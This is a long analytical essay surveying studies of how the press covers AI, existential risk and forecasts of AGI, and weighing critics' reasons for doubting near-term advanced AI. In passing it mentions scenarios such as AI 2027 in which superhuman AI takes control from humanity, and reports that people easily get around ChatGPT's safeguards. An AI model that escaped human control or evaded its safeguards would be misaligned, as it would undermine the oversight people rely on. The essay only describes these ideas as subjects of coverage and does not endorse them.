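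A reader of such coverage might see stories about AI detecting cancer, managing a wind farm and delivering coffee, and come away thinking that "AI" can do anything, although each story was about a separate program with a single use and none covered the possibility that one system might soon do all these jobs. So the same newspaper can exaggerate what AI does now and still give little thought to the rapid-progress view. Someone who has read years of this coverage might also reasonably take a forecast of AGI as more exaggeration.

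The evidence from other countries is similar. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes Canadian research which found that reporters treated AI more as business news than as science, and that traditional outlets included very few critical voices. In Brazil, Hernandes and Corsi studied 3,560 articles that 13 popular outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. About 44% were about the economy, and most of those discussed AI at work. Another 23% were about products, and 26% were about social questions such as elections, deepfakes and health care. The Brazilian study is the only one of these to look entirely at the period after ChatGPT's launch, and it suggests that the industry's influence on coverage continued after the launch.

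### Optimism and danger

Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones in the *Times* over the thirty years they studied. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, who found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of the research. Overall, these findings don't support the complaint, which Nielsen reports hearing in private from many computer scientists and technologists, that the press is obsessed with killer robots.

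Optimism is a broad category in these studies. In Fast and Horvitz's scheme, a paragraph about self-driving cars saving commuters time or a breakthrough in neural networks is optimistic about AI, even if it doesn't imply that machines will one day think as well as people. The workers who rated the paragraphs agreed only about 70% of the time on whether they were optimistic or pessimistic.

The share of the *Times*'s AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, even while the general tone stayed optimistic. Fast and Horvitz found the same upward trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, using a program they trained to recognize this fear. But the rise in the *Times* started from almost nothing, and they found only 231 mentions there in thirty years. These made up under 3% of the paragraphs they collected, even though they counted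 a paragraph if just one of its three readers saw the fear in it.

Danger-related language became more common in AI coverage after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the situation a sentence describes, such as someone making a statement, issuing a warning or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings roughly tripled as a share of the labels.

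Two of the researchers' annotators also read 400 danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after it, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a defense against it, or neither. One annotator judged AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. This change was much larger than the one in the automatic labels, probably because reporters had used danger words often all along but changed what they said about AI's part in the danger.

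The annotators attributed the shift towards danger largely to specific abuses of AI, such as more convincing email fraud and cheating in exams. Most of the new mentions of danger were not about AGI. Vague threats, where a sentence mentioned "AI risks" without saying what they were, also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the danger sentences. These may have referred to anything from human extinction to cheating on homework.

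The volume of AI coverage increased sixfold after ChatGPT's launch. This fits poorly with Hallin's idea that journalists take their cue from powerful people, which implies that an impressive new model should do little to change coverage by itself. The change in tone fits the idea better. Warnings became more common, and in the same period sentences about AI increasingly referred to people making statements and to leaders, including company executives and politicians. The study compares one half-year with another, so it can't show whether the leaders' statements came first.

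Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. They describe a "complex and at times paradoxical" portrayal of AI that swung between its promise for solving social problems and its imminent dangers. Headlines show how outlets chose to present a story, but Roe and Perkins did not analyze the articles themselves, which may have been calmer.

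### The place of existential risk

Some people who study the press also complain that talk of extinction crowds out everything else. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whom Nielsen quotes, calls this the "AI panic" and says it diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination. The best available test of this complaint is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024.

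The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list every negative effect of AI reported in each of 42,853 articles about AI. It found such effects in 16,312 of them. The model then sorted the effects into categories, and an article could count toward several. The researchers analyzed the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had identified.

| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
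|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Invasion of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3% of the AI articles the researchers began with. Reporters wrote about lost jobs and other economic harms more than three times as often. This counts against the idea that extinction dominates the news. But existential risk received almost four times as much attention as environmental harm, which gives Weiss-Blatt's complaint some support.

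The figures are approximate, because GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about how to categorize a harm. The researchers judged that many of these disagreements were reasonable and that about 15% of the labels were plainly wrong. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls, so readers of paywalled newspapers may have seen a different mix of harms.

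Shen's study of the *Wall Street Journal* partly fills that gap, and it doesn't suggest that existential risk was a major theme there either. Shen matched the *Journal*'s topics to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. The kind that includes dangerous capabilities and system failures did not match any topic strongly enough to register. The *Journal* did run at least one article on existential risk, headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". But the method detects only themes that recur across many articles, and articles like that one were apparently too few, or too mixed in with other subjects, to form a separate theme.

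### Differences between left and right

Political leaning affects which AI stories an outlet covers. In the 2018 British coverage, right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Extinction does not obviously belong to either list, so it was unclear in advance which side would take it up.

In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. They mentioned environmental harm in 0.7%, compared with 2.4%. Outlets without a strong leaning reported less on almost every kind of harm. They seem to have been less interested in AI's harms generally, so their lower coverage of existential risk is weak evidence that mainstream journalists thought it disreputable.

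The same three researchers looked at the United States more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of 12,385 articles from six countries. They used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to sort 7,893 American articles by their outlets' politics. Right-wing outlets wrote less than the others about jobs, inequality and the environment, and more about misuse. Their examples of misuse included the government making AI "woke" and chatbots recommending left-wing newspapers. Left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

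About a fifth of the American articles fell into a category called "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which left-wing and right-wing outlets used differently. Left-wing outlets wrote about what AI could not do, for example that ChatGPT has no real moral compass and that people can easily get around its safeguards. Right-wing outlets wrote about AI that was too capable, which might "annihilate humankind" or escape human control. Because the category combines articles that doubt AI's abilities with articles that fear them, its size is not a good measure of how seriously the press treats advanced AI.

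This fits Transformer's complaint that the American left has refused to engage with AI, but it is fairly weak evidence. The researchers illustrated the contrast with examples and did not count how many articles took each position. Only about 460 of the American articles came from outlets rated as right-wing. The sample also leaves out most paywalled news, including much of what politicians and editors read. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarization in British headlines in 2023, so the pattern may be recent, American or both.

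Differences between countries were smaller. In both Europe and the Middle East, existential risk came up in 9.0% of articles on AI's harms. It came up least often in Africa, where outlets focused more on harms to society than outlets in any other region did. In every region, it came up far less often than jobs, misinformation, privacy and discrimination.

### Which stories people tell about AI

Counts of harms don't show how an article frames AI. Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three co-authors proposed in *Nature Human Behaviour* that public discussion of generative AI follows four narratives. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarizes them. In the existential-risk narrative, future AI escapes human control, perhaps catastrophically. In the "effective accelerationist" narrative, developers should move quickly because AI's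 benefits far outweigh its minimal risks. The third narrative focuses on immediate harms such as deepfakes, and the fourth is an attempt to balance present and future risks.

Some believers in rapid progress tell the first two stories, one as a nightmare and the other as a promise. Separating the two is useful because a newspaper could cover the rapid-progress view at length by interviewing optimistic executives, and a study that looked only for coverage of AI's harms would miss those interviews. However, none of the four narratives is mainly about timing, and none is about AI progress stalling. Gilardi and co-authors offered the narratives as a guide to the discussion. According to the Hertie School in Berlin, where one of them works, they also called for empirical research into which interests the narratives serve.

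*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study, examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. It found that all three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. This coverage does not dismiss AI, but it is compatible with thinking that AGI is fifty years away, since an unstoppable technology can still develop slowly.

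Anthis and colleagues used a computer to find frames in the text rather than choosing them beforehand. They analyzed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, ending in April 2023. Their method represents each word as a list of numbers, placing words used in similar ways close together, and then looks for topics that can be combined to reproduce the words' positions. The researchers named each topic based on the words nearest to it. To keep the topics relevant, they used only the text within two sentences of an AI-related term, which was 84 words of a typical 789-word article.

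The newspapers had relatively more topics about the components of AI, such as chips and smart speakers, while Twitter had more about its social consequences. The published topics included one from Twitter called "Existential Risk", whose nearest words included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". The newspapers had a topic called "Dystopia", whose nearest words were mostly variations on "dystopian" and "science fiction".

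That difference is suggestive because people use labels like "science fiction" for boundary-work, but the word lists can't show that reporters used it as an insult. Newspapers review science-fiction novels, and the same analysis found a separate newspaper topic for science-fiction books. Another newspaper topic, which the researchers called "X-risk Campaigns" (x-risk is short for existential risk), had "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons" among its nearest words. People campaign against autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to extinction, so it is hard to know how much of this topic concerned AGI. The published list is also only a selection.

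The interviews are more informative about how people in the field talk to people outside it. Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Concern about the speed of change was already common in 2021 and became more common after ChatGPT. In 2023, one participant admitted to having trouble "thinking beyond the weekend" when asked about the future. But when participants explained their work to family, they often made it sound ordinary. One told relatives that the job was selling data. Another let them assume it was software engineering, because several uncles did that and everyone could see the laptop. They were choosing words their relatives would understand, not hiding anything alarming. A reporter who writes about AI for a general audience has to make similar choices, and the safest words tend to make AI sound like any other software.

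### AGI, advances and setbacks

None of the coding schemes described so far has a category for the claim that AGI is near. Fast and Horvitz came closest, with a pair of categories for a "singularity", a point after which AI transforms human life for good or ill. Allaham and colleagues recorded only harms, so they would have recorded nothing from an article that forecast AGI by 2030 and expected it to cure every disease. Shen counted only text that contained a word for risk or uncertainty. These studies can give a rough idea of how often the press reports fear of advanced AI, but not how often it reports that people expect advanced AI.

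Counting AI terms in news text would need care because some have other meanings. Shen left "LLM", the usual abbreviation for a large language model, out of the search terms because it is also a law degree, and counted "AI" only in capitals to exclude the surname Ai. "AGI" is more ambiguous in American business news, where it commonly means adjusted gross income, a figure on tax returns. "Superintelligence" is less ambiguous but appears in company names and product announcements.

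It would also help to know whether the press gives more coverage to AI's advances or its disappointments. Reporters who discount rapid progress might give a failed product launch more space than an equally important success, while reporters who mostly follow the industry's announcements should give the success more. Fast and Horvitz measured only the disappointments, with a category for "lack of progress", meaning that AI was advancing more slowly than expected, but none for progress that was faster than expected.

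Discussion of AI's lack of progress was most prominent in 1988, when AI companies were cutting back after failing to deliver machines that could recognize objects or reason like people. It became less common over the following decades, apart from a small increase near the end of the period. Many of the later articles recalled the earlier disappointments rather than reporting new ones. So in the mid-2010s, as the technology was taking off, some reporters were still reminding readers of the AI winters. That history would be a sensible reason for caution, but the study doesn't show how much it influenced what they wrote.

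To compare coverage of AI advances and setbacks properly, researchers could ask specialists to pick advances and setbacks of similar importance, without looking at the coverage, and then count the stories about each. Otherwise, a finding that good news gets more space might only mean that there was more good news.

### What the counts miss

Most of these studies count a front-page investigation the same as three paragraphs at the bottom of the business section, and don't account for how many people read each article, though prominence can matter more than the number of articles. Counts can also include articles that mention AI only in passing. Hernandes and Corsi began with 7,514 Brazilian articles that contained the words "artificial intelligence" and kept fewer than half, because AI was not the main subject of the rest. A few reporters can write a disproportionate share of the coverage,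 too. One study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite found that a single journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of the 3,098 AI articles in its sample. If Metz changed his mind about AGI, it would affect the overall results more than if dozens of general reporters changed theirs.

Tone is harder to measure than subject. Fast and Horvitz defined loss of control with reference to Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, so a review of one of those films could in principle have counted as a concern about AI. If GPT-4o lists the harms described in an article that mocks people who fear extinction, the list may include "AI could destroy humanity" without noting the sarcasm. Allaham and colleagues checked the summaries for 50 articles in their six-country study and judged 48 satisfactory, but they checked only whether the model had described the harms correctly, not whether the writer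 believed in them.

The large increase in warnings after ChatGPT has the same limitation, because a reporter can write "Scientists warn that AI could end humanity" whether they think the scientists are right or ridiculous. Grace observed that people find it easier to raise an alarming idea when they have something to point to, and a quotation lets a reporter present the idea without adopting it. Someone would have to read the surrounding text to judge whether the reporter supported the warning, argued against it or mocked it. Ryazanov and colleagues' two annotators agreed somewhat more than 75% of the time on the simpler question of whether AI was the source of a danger, and sarcasm would probably be harder to judge.

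## The reasons given for discounting near-term advanced AI

Many critics who think the press makes too much of AGI have published their reasons, and seven come up often. Only some concern what AI will be able to do. The others concern who is making the forecasts, what the forecasts distract people from, and how soon anyone will feel the effects. These other reasons could all be correct even if AI surpassed every human expert by 2030.

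### A long history of broken promises

In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy had unveiled the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites the article as an early case of overconfidence about AI. The machine was the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed at Cornell. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes it as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images. Rosenblatt encouraged the excitement and, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, talked of building conscious brains that would copy themselves on an assembly line.

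*A brief history of AI* (2021) attributes the first collapse in AI funding partly to the high hopes of the media and the public and partly to researchers who exaggerated what they were about to achieve. Their programs could solve toy problems by combining simple steps, but many real problems proved intractable. Critical official reports in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973 led both governments to reduce their support. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language-processing researchers should talk to the press, quotes the British report's conclusion that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

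Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. Mitchell calls them brittle because they often failed in situations the rules didn't cover. The US government also spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the AI Now Institute describes as a universally acknowledged failure. This program is a more worrying precedent than the perceptron because, as the institute points out, it relied on scaling up computing power and data, as today's frontier companies do.

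Reporters have also seen promises about technology fail during their own careers. In *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the technology critic Max Read recalls the "pivot to video", one of two waves of disruption that he says left the news business worse off. He would like someone prominent to explain why AI will transform the world when crypto did not. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 after the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that attracted fewer people than expected, and has since turned to superintelligence.

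The technologies on this list disappointed people in different ways. Much of what the Navy expected of the perceptron has happened, since computers now talk, see and write, but it took more than half a century. Self-driving cars were also late. Elon Musk kept promising them year after year, when the gap between what AI can do and what society lets it do was still a minor concern. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, writing about that gap, described the cars as safer than human drivers and complained about public resistance to them. Crypto and the metaverse have less in common with AI. Their main problem was that most people had little use for them, whereas AI already "verifiably works across countless domains", as Williams puts it.

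The list also leaves out successes. *NLP Meets the World* cites an argument by the computer scientist James Hendler that AI researchers in the 1980s "disowned" the expert systems that were working in industry and turned to topics on which they had made less progress. A field that stops counting its successes will look as if it has none, so this history gives good reason to distrust promised dates but little reason to think that what was promised will never arrive.

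### How forecasts have fared since 2021

A history of hype consists of forecasts that were too bold, so it can't show whether forecasts about AI usually are. That requires collecting many forecasts in advance and checking them all. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in relevant subjects and others superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Four were about measures of AI progress, and both groups had thought all four outcomes unlikely.

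| What AI went on to achieve | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The four questions overlap, so a single mistake about the pace of AI progress could explain all four misses. But the superforecasters did not underestimate every technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

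Assuming that little would change worked well on most subjects in the tournament, where the average forecaster failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Williams gives a similar principle, that crazy things rarely happen, as a general reason to be skeptical about superintelligence. It's a good principle, but it worked badly for the superforecasters on AI. The tournament doesn't show that people who fear extinction are right, though, because forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

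The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected rapid progress, made much better predictions. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a story about how AI would develop up to 2026. He later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI takes control from humanity. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) goes through the earlier story with him and calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". He foresaw that companies would get better results by letting models work for longer, in teams of cooperating programs, than by making them bigger. He also predicted agents that could use a computer in 2025 and capable AI assistants in 2026. He was wrong to expect a flood of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate political camps, and enough new factories to end the chip shortage.

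*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the claims Kokotajlo's story made about 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 entirely correct. The proportion fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, and claims about technology did better than those about society. The grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. There is also a selection effect, since many people wrote about AI's future in 2021 and readers remember Kokotajlo's story because so much of it came true. However, in some of his mistakes he expected progress to be slower than it was. *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022.

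Kokotajlo's next forecast overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, he and his co-authors estimated in early 2026 that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and said they had pushed back their dates during 2025. Progress then seems to have sped up. Williams cites a November 2026 assessment in which METR, an organization that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration.

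Prominent skeptics have made bad forecasts too. In a March 2025 essay, *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, Marcus called it "outright fanciful" for Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to claim that AI would soon write nearly all code, and noted that Anthropic was still advertising for programmers. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. Amodei's forecast was not fanciful, although the figure covers only one AI company and Marcus was right that people would still have to supervise the work.

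Marcus also accused Amodei of quietly moving his dates. In August 2023 Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like "a generally well-educated human" over an hour's conversation. Marcus treated this as a failed forecast of AGI, but 17 months of the three years remained when he wrote. A model could also seem well educated for an hour without matching people at most intellectual work.

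A few years before 2026, critics often dismissed AI because they thought it only rearranged what people had already worked out. That objection is no longer plausible after the mathematical results of 2026, which are harder for skeptics to explain than any benchmark score. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis and another of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, and produced a proof that a computer checked line by line. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models could not have copied them.

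### Claims that make money

Talk of AGI helps AI companies raise money. Read told CJR that a journalist who announces that AGI is coming does Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a large favor, and that journalists who adopt the industry's way of talking "become part of the industry". The AI Now Institute argues that companies need AGI to remain on the horizon so that investors keep paying for data centers. Alarming forecasts can also be profitable. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) says that someone from the industry announces that AI will kill everyone whenever the subject drops out of the news. When alarm about AI filled the news in September 2026, *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026) called the coverage a journalistic failure that delighted the industry.

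Readers should trust people less when they profit from being believed, and Bayes' rule can be used to estimate roughly how much less. Suppose a reader puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20% and then hears an AI executive predict it. Assume the executive would be 95% likely to make that prediction if AGI is that close, and 90% likely even if it is far off, since executives with shares to sell would probably say so anyway. The reader should then multiply the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 0.95/0.90, which raises the probability from 20% to about 21%.

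If the forecast instead comes from someone with nothing to gain, who would have a 90% chance of making it if AGI were close and a 30% chance if it were not, the odds triple and the reader's probability rises to about 43%. The executive's motive therefore makes the forecast almost worthless as evidence that AGI is close, but doesn't make it evidence against that. The executive's forecast should barely change the reader's estimate, and the reader needs other evidence to improve it.

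The fact that companies profit from a claim counts against it only if they make the claim more often when it is false. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, comes close to saying that they do, since he thinks the industry uses fantasies of technological dominance to cover up its financial shortcomings. If companies talked up AGI mainly when their products were disappointing, a burst of such talk would be a reason to doubt it. But companies have recently kept talking about AGI while their models improved quickly, which doesn't fit that pattern well.

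Plenty of evidence doesn't depend on trusting executives. Anyone with the right software can check a proof, and the Olympiad publishes its problems. Williams notes that some of the field's pioneers and some people with strong forecasting records also take imminent superintelligence seriously, and not all of them work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

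The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. In a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that the tech giants have spread a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. Ball's argument is better than the one about profit because it also applies to people who have resigned. But it is a reason to check insiders' predictions, and when they are checked, the superforecasters, most of whom had no ties to the industry, turn out to have been worse at forecasting AI than the experts.

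Journalists have their own reasons to want to discount advanced AI. Camille Bromley, who interviewed Read for CJR, wondered whether they have a "reflexive skepticism" about AI because they don't like the idea that it could replace them. If a columnist would have scoffed at AGI whatever the evidence, readers learn very little from the scoffing.

### Claims that come from a movement

Other critics think the people predicting superintelligence are sincere, and see their sincerity as the problem. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, traces the race to build superintelligence to a group of overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. They include transhumanism, which aims to re-engineer human beings with technology, effective altruism, which tries to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. According to Torres, they all aim for a civilization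 of digital "posthumans" spread across the universe, and every major company in the race emerged from the movement. Torres, who belonged to it from 2009 to 2019, wants reporters to learn this history before they interview people such as Kokotajlo.

The media critic Jeff Jarvis makes the point more rudely in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026), objecting that "AI cultists" mislead the public with words like "safety" and "humanity", and that credulous reporters adopt these words. In an earlier essay, he argued that the cultists' ideology is the real story about AI, and complained that the press treats AI executives as intellectuals although many of them left college early. Downes (2026), who quotes the essay in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, calls it "overstated and even crude" but "not wrong". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, likewise describes tech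 "prophets" who say that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it.

Calling people cultists and pointing to their missing degrees is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described. It may fairly describe how a group behaves, but it doesn't show whether the group's forecasts are right. A movement with strange hopes for the distant future might still be good at predicting what models will do next year. Kokotajlo, one of the people Torres is warning reporters about, apparently was good at such predictions.

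Readers do have good reason to be careful about agreement among the movement's members. If ten forecasters read the same blogs, attend the same conferences and revise their dates after talking to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers, because they may all have copied one mistake. This applies especially to their beliefs about distant events, such as extinction, which nobody has been able to check.

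Torres's history also clashes with the idea that AGI is a sales pitch. Torres says that the companies' founders wanted a utopia and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT's release. If so, the founders believed in superintelligence before they could make much money by saying so. Both accounts can be partly true, since people can sincerely believe something that also makes them rich, but a critic can't dismiss the same forecast as both a cynical lie and a religious conviction.

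Torres also takes superintelligence seriously, and thinks humanity will probably die out if the companies succeed in building it, even if it does exactly what they want. A reporter persuaded by Torres would presumably cover superintelligence more, quote different people, and ask the companies much harsher questions.

### Disputes about the goal and the route

Read has probably made the clearest argument that AGI is too vague to report on. He told CJR that no widely accepted definition has "a measurable component", and that people wrongly imagine a single moment, as when Dr. Frankenstein throws the switch. He prefers to think of large language models as similar to the printing press, a new way to store and search human knowledge. He also says a writer can drop the term without claiming AI is weak or useless.

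The AI Now Institute also says that benchmarks with grand names, such as Humanity's Last Exam, measure only a narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions and are poor proxies for the ability to cure cancer. It cites Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks researchers should be testing whether models can challenge what they were taught, rather than whether they are obedient students.

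One question in the forecasting tournament shows how bad the problem of definition can be. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, so a forecaster has to estimate both what AI will be able to do and whether Bostrom will call it AGI. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

But anyone can avoid the problem by asking about something definite, as the tournament did with the Olympiad. Nobody needed to define AGI to see that the superforecasters had been wrong. A reporter could ask an executive which jobs a model will be able to do, by what date, and how an outsider could tell. Part of the institute's complaint also doesn't apply to the mathematics of 2026, since an unsolved problem, unlike an exam question, has no known answer. Read's advice about the word "AGI" remains sensible, but it doesn't imply that rapid progress is unlikely.

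Skeptics can point to a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scholarly societies, published in March 2025. According to the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for it. Marcus calls it embarrassing that readers of *The New York Times*'s opinion pages would never guess this, and contrasts these "trained, accomplished academics" with podcasters and influencers.

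The complaint about the *Times* was fair, because a columnist who tells readers that AGI is coming should mention that most experts doubt the usual route to it. But those questions were about methods, not the dates that the rapid-progress view predicts. Someone could answer that scaling alone won't work and still expect researchers to find what's missing within three years. Kokotajlo took a similar view in his 2021 story. "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", he wrote of 2025, but he expected progress to continue by other means.

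The survey also came out four months before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and well before the proofs of 2026, so some respondents may have changed their minds since. In the tournament, experts gave the AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. The experts were therefore better judges of AI progress, but they still underestimated it. Their doubts deserve some weight, though less than Marcus gave them in 2025.

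### Harms that have already arrived

For many critics on the left, the main objection is that talk of superintelligence takes attention away from what AI companies are doing now. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) says the industry uses the threat of an apocalypse to misdirect both opposition and regulation. The AI Now Institute, which makes this argument in the most detail, says the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems harm people, and gives companies an excuse for harms such as pollution. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate impact of data centers on the grounds that people weren't going to solve climate change without AI anyway.

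This argument is about what reporters should cover, so it doesn't depend on whether AGI is near or how accurate past forecasts have been. An editor could accept every forecast in *AI 2027* and still decide that a local story about a polluting data center was more useful to readers.

This argument depends on attention being so scarce that stories about extinction push out stories about discrimination. Stories about extinction may instead make readers more interested in AI's harms generally. Only a small share of articles in the 27-country study of news coverage mentioned extinction, which doesn't look like crowding out, and a survey experiment found no sign that reading about existential risk made people care less about immediate harms. The institute's worry about governments is harder to test, since officials could neglect today's harms because they are preoccupied with the prospect of AGI,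 because companies have lobbied them, or because they were never very interested.

The objection is also stronger against talk of extinction than against the view that AI is progressing rapidly. If AI will soon be able to do most office work, the workers, renters and taxpayers whom these critics want to protect urgently need to know. Someone who cares mainly about jobs and inequality has at least as much reason to follow AI's progress as someone who cares about the far future.

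### An economy that has barely noticed

Many economists and business writers accept that AI is powerful but expect its effects to be slow. *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem* (Henriques, 2026) makes this case to investors. The AI Now Institute cites a test that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, proposed in 2025: whether the world economy is growing at 10% a year. Actual growth is far below that rate.

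Narayanan and Kapoor give the scholarly version in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Both changed almost everything, but only as fast as people could rebuild factories and offices around them. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), stresses that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable. It also tells readers who adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood it. The argument is about how slowly societies absorb inventions, so the quality of a new model neither supports nor refutes it.

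Some believers in rapid progress have overestimated AI revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that it would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do?*, an early-2026 review of his forecasts, calls this his clearest miss, since the best figure then was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with months to go, was not so bad. That seems fair, but the forecast was still too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

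Slow growth is weak evidence against the rapid-progress view, because some of its supporters expected slow growth too. Kokotajlo wrote in a 2021 story that AI would not have raised economic growth by 2026. He told Collier that, if anything, he had underestimated how widely people would use AI, since he expected chatbots to have hundreds of millions of regular users and they have more than a billion. The optimists and the skeptics disagree mainly about what happens after AI can do most intellectual work. Until then, both would expect the economy to look ordinary.

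This is therefore the strongest of the seven reasons for doubting that life will change dramatically by 2030, but one of the weakest for doubting that AI's abilities will. A chip factory takes years to build no matter who designed the chips. Kokotajlo himself was wrong about the factories, although he disputes that he generally underestimates how long physical things take.

### Doubting what AI can do and doubting how fast it will matter

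Williams considers himself a skeptic about superintelligence, but he has little patience with people who call current models "fancy auto-complete" or confidently predict that progress is about to hit a wall. He reserves the term "responsible AI scepticism" for the position of people who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that what comes next will be as fast or as large as believers expect, and the psychologist Steven Pinker is one of his examples. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, so that readers can care about making AI safe without expecting it to kill them.

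Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether a person takes AI's potential to transform society seriously, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously and ignore the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology down as the main way to protect society. Others treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and insist that AI must fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues complain that few people take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. For example, when someone points out that clinical trials will delay an AI-designed drug, the discussion tends to stop there, though the obvious next question is whether trials can be made faster without making them less safe.

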